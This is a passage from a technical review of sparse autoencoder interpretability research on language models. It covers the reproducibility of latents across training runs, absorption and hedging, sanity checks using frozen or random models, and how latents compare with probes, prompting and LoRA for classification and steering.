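The vector (3, 3) has the code (3, 3, 0, 0) if the encoder uses the first pair and (0, 0, 2.24, 2.24) if it uses the second. Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly with two active latents. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second, and comparing their dictionaries would not reveal the difference. The theorem only establishes that such dictionaries exist, so researchers have to measure the codes of trained autoencoders.

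In Pythia-160M, matched directions in pairs of TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.81. But of the latents active on a token in either run, only 40% were active in both. Each run had 40 active latents per token, so the two shared roughly 23. Some of the disagreement comes from latents with no good counterpart, but the set of active latents was clearly less reproducible than one would expect from the average similarity.

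Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to make the codes more stable. AbsTopK keeps the largest values regardless of sign, so one latent can represent both directions along a line. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty, based on the restricted isometry property, on groups of overlapping directions. The last version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the encoder's single pass with five steps.

| Design | Squared error | Average similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
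|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

On artificial data, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error but the least stable codes. The iSAE was more stable than TopK, but most of the gain came from allowing negative values, and adding the penalty reduced stability. The sources of instability in the theory are real, but removing them is not yet enough to make the codes stable on a real language model's activations.

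### Small changes to the input

Within a single autoencoder, adding adjectives can also change which latents are active on a noun. Bolik and colleagues compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents. One might expect those latents to stay active and a few more to join them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

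Absorption could explain this if a "yellow shovel" latent replaced a more general one, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. At the noun, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had pre-activations close to zero rather than strongly negative, so the encoder was usually no longer detecting the pattern there.

This differs from seed dependence because the dictionary stays the same. It may also reflect a real change in the model, which computes a different activation vector for "shovel" when it follows "yellow". But it makes it risky to treat the active latents as a list of the properties that the model represents a thing as having.

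### Curved and multidimensional features

Some features have no single best set of directions. For instance, a model might represent the days of the week around a circle, which lies in a plane. An autoencoder could cover this plane with the three directions from the earlier example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees would work just as well if the data were spread evenly around the circle. The similarity between each direction and its nearest counterpart in the other set is only 0.5, so all three latents would count as orphans. Yet both runs would have found the same plane and could rebuild the same vectors. With more dimensions, there are more ways to rotate the directions, so a match is less likely.

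Curved features cause a similar problem. The years in a century might lie along a curve, which an autoencoder can only approximate with several straight directions, each covering part of it. The boundaries between these parts can differ from run to run. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhalla and colleagues that describes autoencoders covering curved shapes with many fragmentary latents.

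Dooms and colleagues propose latents that compute squares instead of ordinary dot products. For a plane with perpendicular directions u and v, one such latent could compute

z = (u · x)² + (v · x)²

This is the squared length of the part of x that lies in the plane. It stays the same around the circle, and any other perpendicular pair in the plane would give the same value. One latent can therefore represent the whole plane without depending on a particular choice of directions within it. Dooms and colleagues found that multidimensional shapes were common in language models and that combining squares this way reduced reconstruction error.

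Their autoencoders, which were built on different assumptions about the shape of features, also learned different dictionaries of latents but recovered the same subspace of the activations. This resembles what Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents, and suggests that subspaces are easier to reproduce than the individual latents within them.

### Can better training remove the disagreement?

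Researchers who see seed dependence as a flaw in training have made some progress in reducing it. Wang and colleagues extended the Matryoshka idea by giving every latent a fixed place in the order. On their artificial data, this raised the latents' similarity to the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2, the earliest latents were more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability across the whole dictionary was lower.

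Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders first, and the final training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, apparently because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Longer training alone does not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

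If training runs differ because many sets of directions can describe the same subspace equally well, there may be nothing to fix. A method that always produced the same directions for a circle would be convenient, but those directions would be no more correct than any others. On this view, researchers should compare subspaces between runs and avoid attaching much meaning to the individual latents inside them. This view fits the unstable latents well, but it is less relevant to the half of GPT-2's latents that reappeared in nearly every run.

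Paulo and Belrose conclude more broadly that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of the model's features. If a latent reappears across seeds, we can rule out the random start as its cause, but it may still be a side effect of the training objective, which every run shares. For example, a larger dictionary would tend to split base64 into several latents from any starting point.

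A researcher who wants to rely on a particular latent can train a second autoencoder and look for it there, which takes little compute for small models. If the latent is missing, the researcher can check whether several other latents cover the same subspace. The absence of a latent from one dictionary is weak evidence about the model. For example, a dictionary might have no latent for deception even though the model represents it, because another seed or dictionary size might have produced one.

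## Do latents match the features the model uses?

A latent that reappears in every training run may not correspond to anything the language model uses. Researchers make three separate claims about latents, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent is interpretable | The texts that activate it share a recognisable pattern |
| It matches a feature the model represents | It agrees with something known independently, such as a probe's direction, and does not appear equally often in a model that lacks the feature |
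| The model's computation depends on it | Changing the activations along its direction changes the output as predicted, and more than comparable changes do |

The third claim is about a direction because the model never computes the latent itself.

Only the first claim is true of the "nature" latent from the model with shuffled weights. A model can also represent a property without using it. Conversely, some latents have a clear effect on the output even though nobody can find a pattern in the texts that activate them.

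### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested recovery on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true direction, they checked whether any decoder direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

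In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features were active on about 6% of vectors and the rarest on about three in a million.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With uneven frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67%, although one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

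The low percentages are less serious than they look because almost all the recovered features were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for just over half of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. But a researcher may be looking for a rare feature, which the autoencoder is less likely to recover.

Active features also interfere with each other more in these data than in a typical residual stream. If 20 random directions are active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one reading is typically about 0.44. With 100 active directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.21. Still, TopK's 99.9% shows that recovery was possible despite the interference. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions. TopK was also the best of the four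 on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues tested the evaluation methods instead. They trained autoencoders in which some parts had to stay random, and checked whether the scores fell. If a score measures how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, these versions should do much worse. There were three:

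- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows are random and never change, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

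| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5.

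Causal editing replaces some of the latent activations on one word with those from another. For example, it might give "Paris" some of the values from "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Labels were also nearly as accurate for the best frozen design as for the fully trained autoencoder, averaging 0.87 (the paper also gives 0.88) against 0.90. The paper's main comparisons use the best frozen design for each test, and no single frozen design achieved all these scores. The best frozen design scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better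 in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The gaps are nevertheless surprisingly small. One possible reason is that labels and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn useful patterns when the decoder is frozen, so a good label is weak evidence that the latent's decoder direction is right. Freezing the encoder made the labels much worse than freezing the decoder did, and only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7.

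The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have the form

0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. The latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature in direction u, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but it can still learn a lot about one. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

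A larger dictionary raises probing scores because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any common property by chance.

The editing scores at the other two layers are hard to interpret, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, since it never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others. At those layers, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51–0.53 and frozen ones 0.48–0.52. One frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

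The experiments show that good scores on these tests do not establish that an autoencoder has found the model's features. Trained latents may still be less arbitrary than random ones, and the tests may be too weak to detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that researchers train frozen versions alongside any new design and report the difference in scores on each test.

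### Autoencoders trained on random models

Another check is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

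In the larger models, the random and trained versions had similar label scores and reconstruction scores. In the smallest, the random versions had clearly lower label scores. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input is still ordinary text. The word "river" always has the same embedding, and the random layers transform it in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "river", and the label will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding as a control, the label scores fell almost to chance.

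A random layer can also preserve a sparse code. If x is a sparse sum of directions aᵢ with strengths zᵢ, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂) + … + zₘ(Waₘ)

The code z is the same even though the directions have changed. Experiments with small random networks suggest that such networks may even make data look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues do not decide which of these effects explains their results.

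The trained and random models did differ clearly in one way. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract patterns, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. A latent labelled "the word river" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything, but a latent that responds to the same idea in many different words is harder to explain without learning.

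Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They point out that chess data differ from language, where many concepts are rare and correspond to particular words. As described earlier, using random weights in GPT-2 sharply reduced the share of latents that reappeared across seeds. Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores often fail to reveal what more autoencoders find in a trained model, not that they find nothing more.

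### Absorption in a spelling task

Absorption can leave a latent inactive when its feature is present, as with the earlier punctuation latent that did not respond to commas. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 to name the first letter of a word, and trained a probe to recognise each letter from the model's activations.

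In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it is inactive on the word "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can name it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", is active instead.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a unit direction s, and what is specific to the word "short" by a perpendicular unit direction w. The activation vector for "short" is then s + w. For simplicity, suppose the vector for another S word, "snake", is just s. An autoencoder starts with one latent for s and another for w. The second latent then absorbs s into its direction, so it can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41. The first latent now has to be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of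 s. If its encoder row is s − w, its dot product is 1 with the vector for "snake" and 0 with the vector for "short".

| Word | Activation vector | Code before absorption | Code after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | s + w | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both codes give perfect reconstructions, but the second is sparser, so it has a lower penalty under both L0 and L1. The word "short" always starts with S, so w never appears without s, and adding s to the second latent's direction doesn't worsen the reconstruction. The first latent then represents "starts with S, except for short".

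Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They used four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of vectors and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents learned them all perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent switched off whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent learned the sum of both features' directions. This lowered the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 without increasing the reconstruction error.

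The researchers also checked that latent 1085 carries the information about S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing latent 1085 affected the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the S direction and that the autoencoder has spread it over several latents.

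"A is for Absorption" found some absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The paper's measure probably underestimates it, because it only counts cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. The measure also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already copied information about the word's first letter to a later token.

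Much of this evidence comes from spelling tasks, and absorption rates could differ for other features. Cao and colleagues still used the first-letter task in 2026 to compare absorption between autoencoder designs. But the mechanism is general, because many features imply a broader one. If a latent for deception is inactive, the model may still be representing deception, with a more specific latent active instead.

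### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption can happen even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. If the dictionary has too few latents, they may instead combine features that tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty.

For example, suppose that features a and b have perpendicular directions, that both are rare, and that b accompanies a half the time but never occurs without it. The dictionary has only one latent for the two. If its direction is exactly a, the average squared error is 0 when a occurs alone and 1 when both occur, or 0.5 overall. The best direction is

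0.85a + 0.53b

which lowers the average error to 0.19. The latent may still look like a latent for a, but its direction points 32 degrees away from it. Anyone who used it to steer the model would also add some of b. If a and b were independent and equally rare, they would hardly ever coincide, and there would be little reason to mix them.

The paper argues that autoencoders for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and that many of those features are correlated. Hedging is worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption is more common in wider ones, so changing the width tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smallest groups are narrow dictionaries, so they presumably hedge more. The paper proposes a modified Matryoshka design to address this.

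The wrong number of active latents also causes errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with an average of 11 active features. Autoencoders with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11 learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, especially the latents for common features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

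In another example, an L0 only slightly below the true value (1.8 instead of 2) was enough to mix correlated features. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, if a single value exists. Chanin and colleagues found that the latents for first letters in Gemma 2 were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second half. They warn against treating either range as optimal, because the results varied between letters. These results suggest that too few active latents do more harm than too many, although researchers often prefer the autoencoder with the fewest for a given reconstruction error.

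### Interventions and dense latents

Despite these problems, some latents may still match something the model uses. The best evidence comes from interventions whose effects researchers could predict, such as the experiments on the Arabic-script latent and on the word "short".

Latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, called dense latents, are harder to judge because they are not sparse and often have no obvious meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* presents evidence that many of them reflect something in the model rather than a failure of training. The researchers removed the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents evidently come from a particular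 part of the activation space.

Most of these latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Dorrell shows that the training objective alone can produce such pairs. The split into two latents therefore comes from the autoencoder, while the line they both lie along comes from the model.

Some dense latents have fairly simple functions. Several in the early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant for every token. At layer 25, one latent that is active on 16% of tokens changes the scores of words and word pieces depending on their first letter. Of the 100 it affects most, 98 start with R.

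Another group of latents affects how certain the model is about its next token. Removing one latent's direction changed this certainty far more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held fixed the final step that rescales the activation vector, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence through the rescaling. The texts that activate these latents show no clear pattern, so the latents have a function but no good input label. Others in the same group had little effect on certainty.

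One group of latents seems to change meaning from text to text. In one text, the first latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the second on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two were active on healthcare and on a press conference. The researchers steered the model with each latent and had another model judge which topic the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the topics came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may mark which of the current topics is active. If so, no fixed label could describe it, although it would still have a role in the computation.

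Similar latents in different models are further evidence. Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on different language models and found that many latents had close counterparts, which would be unlikely if those latents were accidents of one model's training. However, models trained on similar text learn similar statistics, and latents for single words appear even in models with random weights. Matches are therefore more informative for abstract patterns than for individual words.

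### When can recovery be expected?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one example, two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. When both are active, they mostly cancel, so the code contains only 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. If only one feature is ever active at a time, nothing cancels and the autoencoder can recover every strength exactly.

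The theorem also requires the angle between any two feature directions to be at least 90 degrees. At most 2d directions can meet this condition in d dimensions, so the theorem covers only mild superposition. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the limit is 4,608 directions. Even the pentagon doesn't meet the condition, because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed list, and that small groups of these directions are far enough apart for the code to be unique. They then prove that a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most common features, provided that its sparsity is right and its error is close to the best possible. A feature is certain to be recovered if

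pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often feature i is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all the features after the m most common. In other words, a feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m. Their simulations recovered many more than this.

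The theory fits the finding that autoencoders recover common features first. But it seems to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where three of the four designs failed even though the dictionary had room for every feature. They probably failed because training did not get close to the best solution. The true dictionary with the true codes would have left no error, while the trained autoencoders left 29% of the variance unexplained. The theorem also allows the codes to be computed in any way, whereas a real autoencoder has to use its simple encoder.

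Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to one with 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Latents therefore depend less on dictionary size and training data than the work on feature splitting might suggest.

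The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in very large dictionaries. For words that start with "a", the best latent became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again. This dip in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries.

This result need not contradict Dorrell's proof that the best dictionary never has a latent that is active only when a more general one is. The proof assumes an L1 penalty, which discourages every extra active latent. TopK has no such penalty, so merging two latents helps only when k is too small to use both. If this explanation is right, at least some absorption comes from setting k too low and can be avoided.

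The matches are good evidence that the dictionaries reflect stable structure in the two embedding models' vectors, but weaker evidence that the models consist of atomic features, because every dictionary came from the same kind of autoencoder. The tests also involved no interventions, so they do not show whether later computation depends on the directions the autoencoders found.

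## When does the code serve better than the raw activations?

A sparse code could be useful for detecting a topic or changing what a model writes, even if its latents don't match the features the model uses. The natural comparison is with the raw activation vector, which doesn't require training an autoencoder.

### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the code with the raw activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. The researchers ran each text through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and took the last token's activation vector at layer 20. They trained some classifiers on this vector and others on its code from a Gemma Scope autoencoder.

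They trained classifiers on the activations using five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For the code, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

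With many autoencoders to choose from, a few will beat the activations on any given task by luck. To guard against this, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data, then checked whether having latents among the options improved results on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including latents as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

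The researchers had expected latents to help more when the data were poor, so they also tested harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no average improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average improvement |
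| Shifted inputs | test texts in another language, for example | often worse than logistic regression on activations |

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When the 2025 study did the same on 60 of its tasks, latents won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the classifiers on raw activations were still limited to the last token. After the study added one that could also use the whole text, latents won 8.7% of the time.

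### Why might a code have helped?

The encoder computes the code z from the activation vector x and nothing else. Any classifier g that works on the code can therefore also work on the activations, by running the encoder f first:

g(z) = g(f(x))

The reverse doesn't hold. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.8, pre-activations of 0.1 and 0.7 both become 0. Two activation vectors that differ only in this way have the same code, and no classifier on the code can tell them apart. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality,

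I(c; z) ≤ I(c; x)

where c is the concept and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Peng and colleagues offer this loss of information as a reason why latents do worse at detection.

The inequality limits how well the best possible classifier can do, but a researcher with twenty examples is unlikely to find that classifier. Gemma's activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions at this size, so some direction will almost always separate twenty of them perfectly, however they are labelled. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that the direction is right.

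Suppose instead that one latent out of 16,384 is active exactly when the concept is present, and that each of the others is active on a random half of the texts. The chance that a given wrong latent agrees with all twenty labels is 1 in 2²⁰. The expected number of wrong latents that do so is

16,384 / 2²⁰ = 1/64

Twenty examples would then usually be enough to identify the right latent, because the code would leave far fewer candidates to choose from than the raw activations, even though it would contain no extra information.

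The results suggest that such a latent is often missing. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but when the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Classifiers also did better with more latents and with autoencoders that were less sparse, whereas we would expect the opposite if each concept had one clean latent. But the researchers point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary classifiers. The negative result is therefore better evidence about how useful latents are for classification than about whether they match features.

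### The Golden Gate Bridge

Steering means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept or behaves in a chosen way. In 2024, Anthropic used steering to make Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers held the bridge latent at a high value while the model was writing, which added the bridge direction to the activations at every token, even in text unrelated to the bridge.

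This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output as the label suggests. It is much weaker evidence that latents are a good steering method, because anyone who wants a chatbot to talk about the bridge can ask it to.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with prompting and other alternatives. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two in the 9-billion-parameter one. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each already had a latent that supposedly represented it. For methods that need training, GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, giving 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive.

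In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, even if the response is fluent and mentions the concept but ignores the instruction. This matters because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

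The table gives averages over the four layers. "Difference in means" uses the average activation vector of texts with the concept minus that of texts without it. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
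| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the failure at detection came from the latents' labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored these labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words did about as well.

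Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering. Linear probes show the same pattern more clearly, since they are nearly the best at detection but steer worse than latents. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept can evidently be a poor one for making the model write about it.

### Choosing latents for their effect

If detecting and steering are different jobs, a latent for steering should be chosen by its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a quick test for this:

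1. Use the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent raised to a very high value.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest as its next word, and compute (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the unchanged model. The result is the output score.

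One latent at layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, with an output score of 0.81, promotes forms of the word "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". A latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at low and medium strengths, and at a high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Most latents with high output scores were in the last third of the layers, and few of them also responded to the words they promoted.

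Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

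Part of the two- to threefold improvement the researchers describe has nothing to do with choosing latents. At layer 31, repeating the test accounts for three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. At layer 20, the repeat accounts for less than a third.

The averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. Steering towards an excluded concept would require another latent or another method. So selection helps, but the table makes latents look closer to LoRA than they are.

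*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) supports the basic finding. In three models, selecting latents by output score raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29, and selecting them by a different measure of their effect on the output raised the scores further.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent got the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in other posts. After removing latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each site.

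On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of the benefit came from matching latents to labels more carefully. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents labelled by Neuronpedia, the scores were close to AxBench's, so a more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the gain. However, LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts, and the Stack Exchange tags were probably easier, since prompting also did better with them.

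Prompting still beat latents in this study. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for testing what a latent does than for controlling a product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not steadily improve results for any selection method it tested, because some of those latents had little effect or a harmful one.

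### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. The title of its post, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, refers to "negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks", meaning practical uses such as classification. Peng and colleagues describe the decision as a response to AxBench and the study with 113 tasks. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both that study and the post.

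The team continued to work on the method and released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. That month, Nanda and other researchers published a toolkit that uses latents to analyse collections of text, for example to find how two models' outputs differ.

Other companies have also continued this work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a closely related kind of sparse dictionary to trace how a model writes rhymes and adds numbers, and the Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026. Most of this work uses latents to explore a model or a set of texts, and much less of it is meant to outperform a classifier or a prompt.

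### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that latents should be useful for finding concepts the researcher can't name in advance. In the tasks where latents failed, the researcher had to start with a named concept, such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Once we can name a concept, we can collect examples and train a classifier, or write a prompt. Someone asking what makes people click on a headline is still looking for the concept and needs a list of candidates, which a dictionary of labelled latents provides.

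In Anthropic's study of rhyme, for example, a model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then one ending in "rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether it had planned the rhyme. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, they found active units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit". Interventions on these units confirmed that the model was planning ahead. A classifier for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one. The finding also depended on the unit being specific to "rabbit", since one that responded to all animals would not have settled the question.

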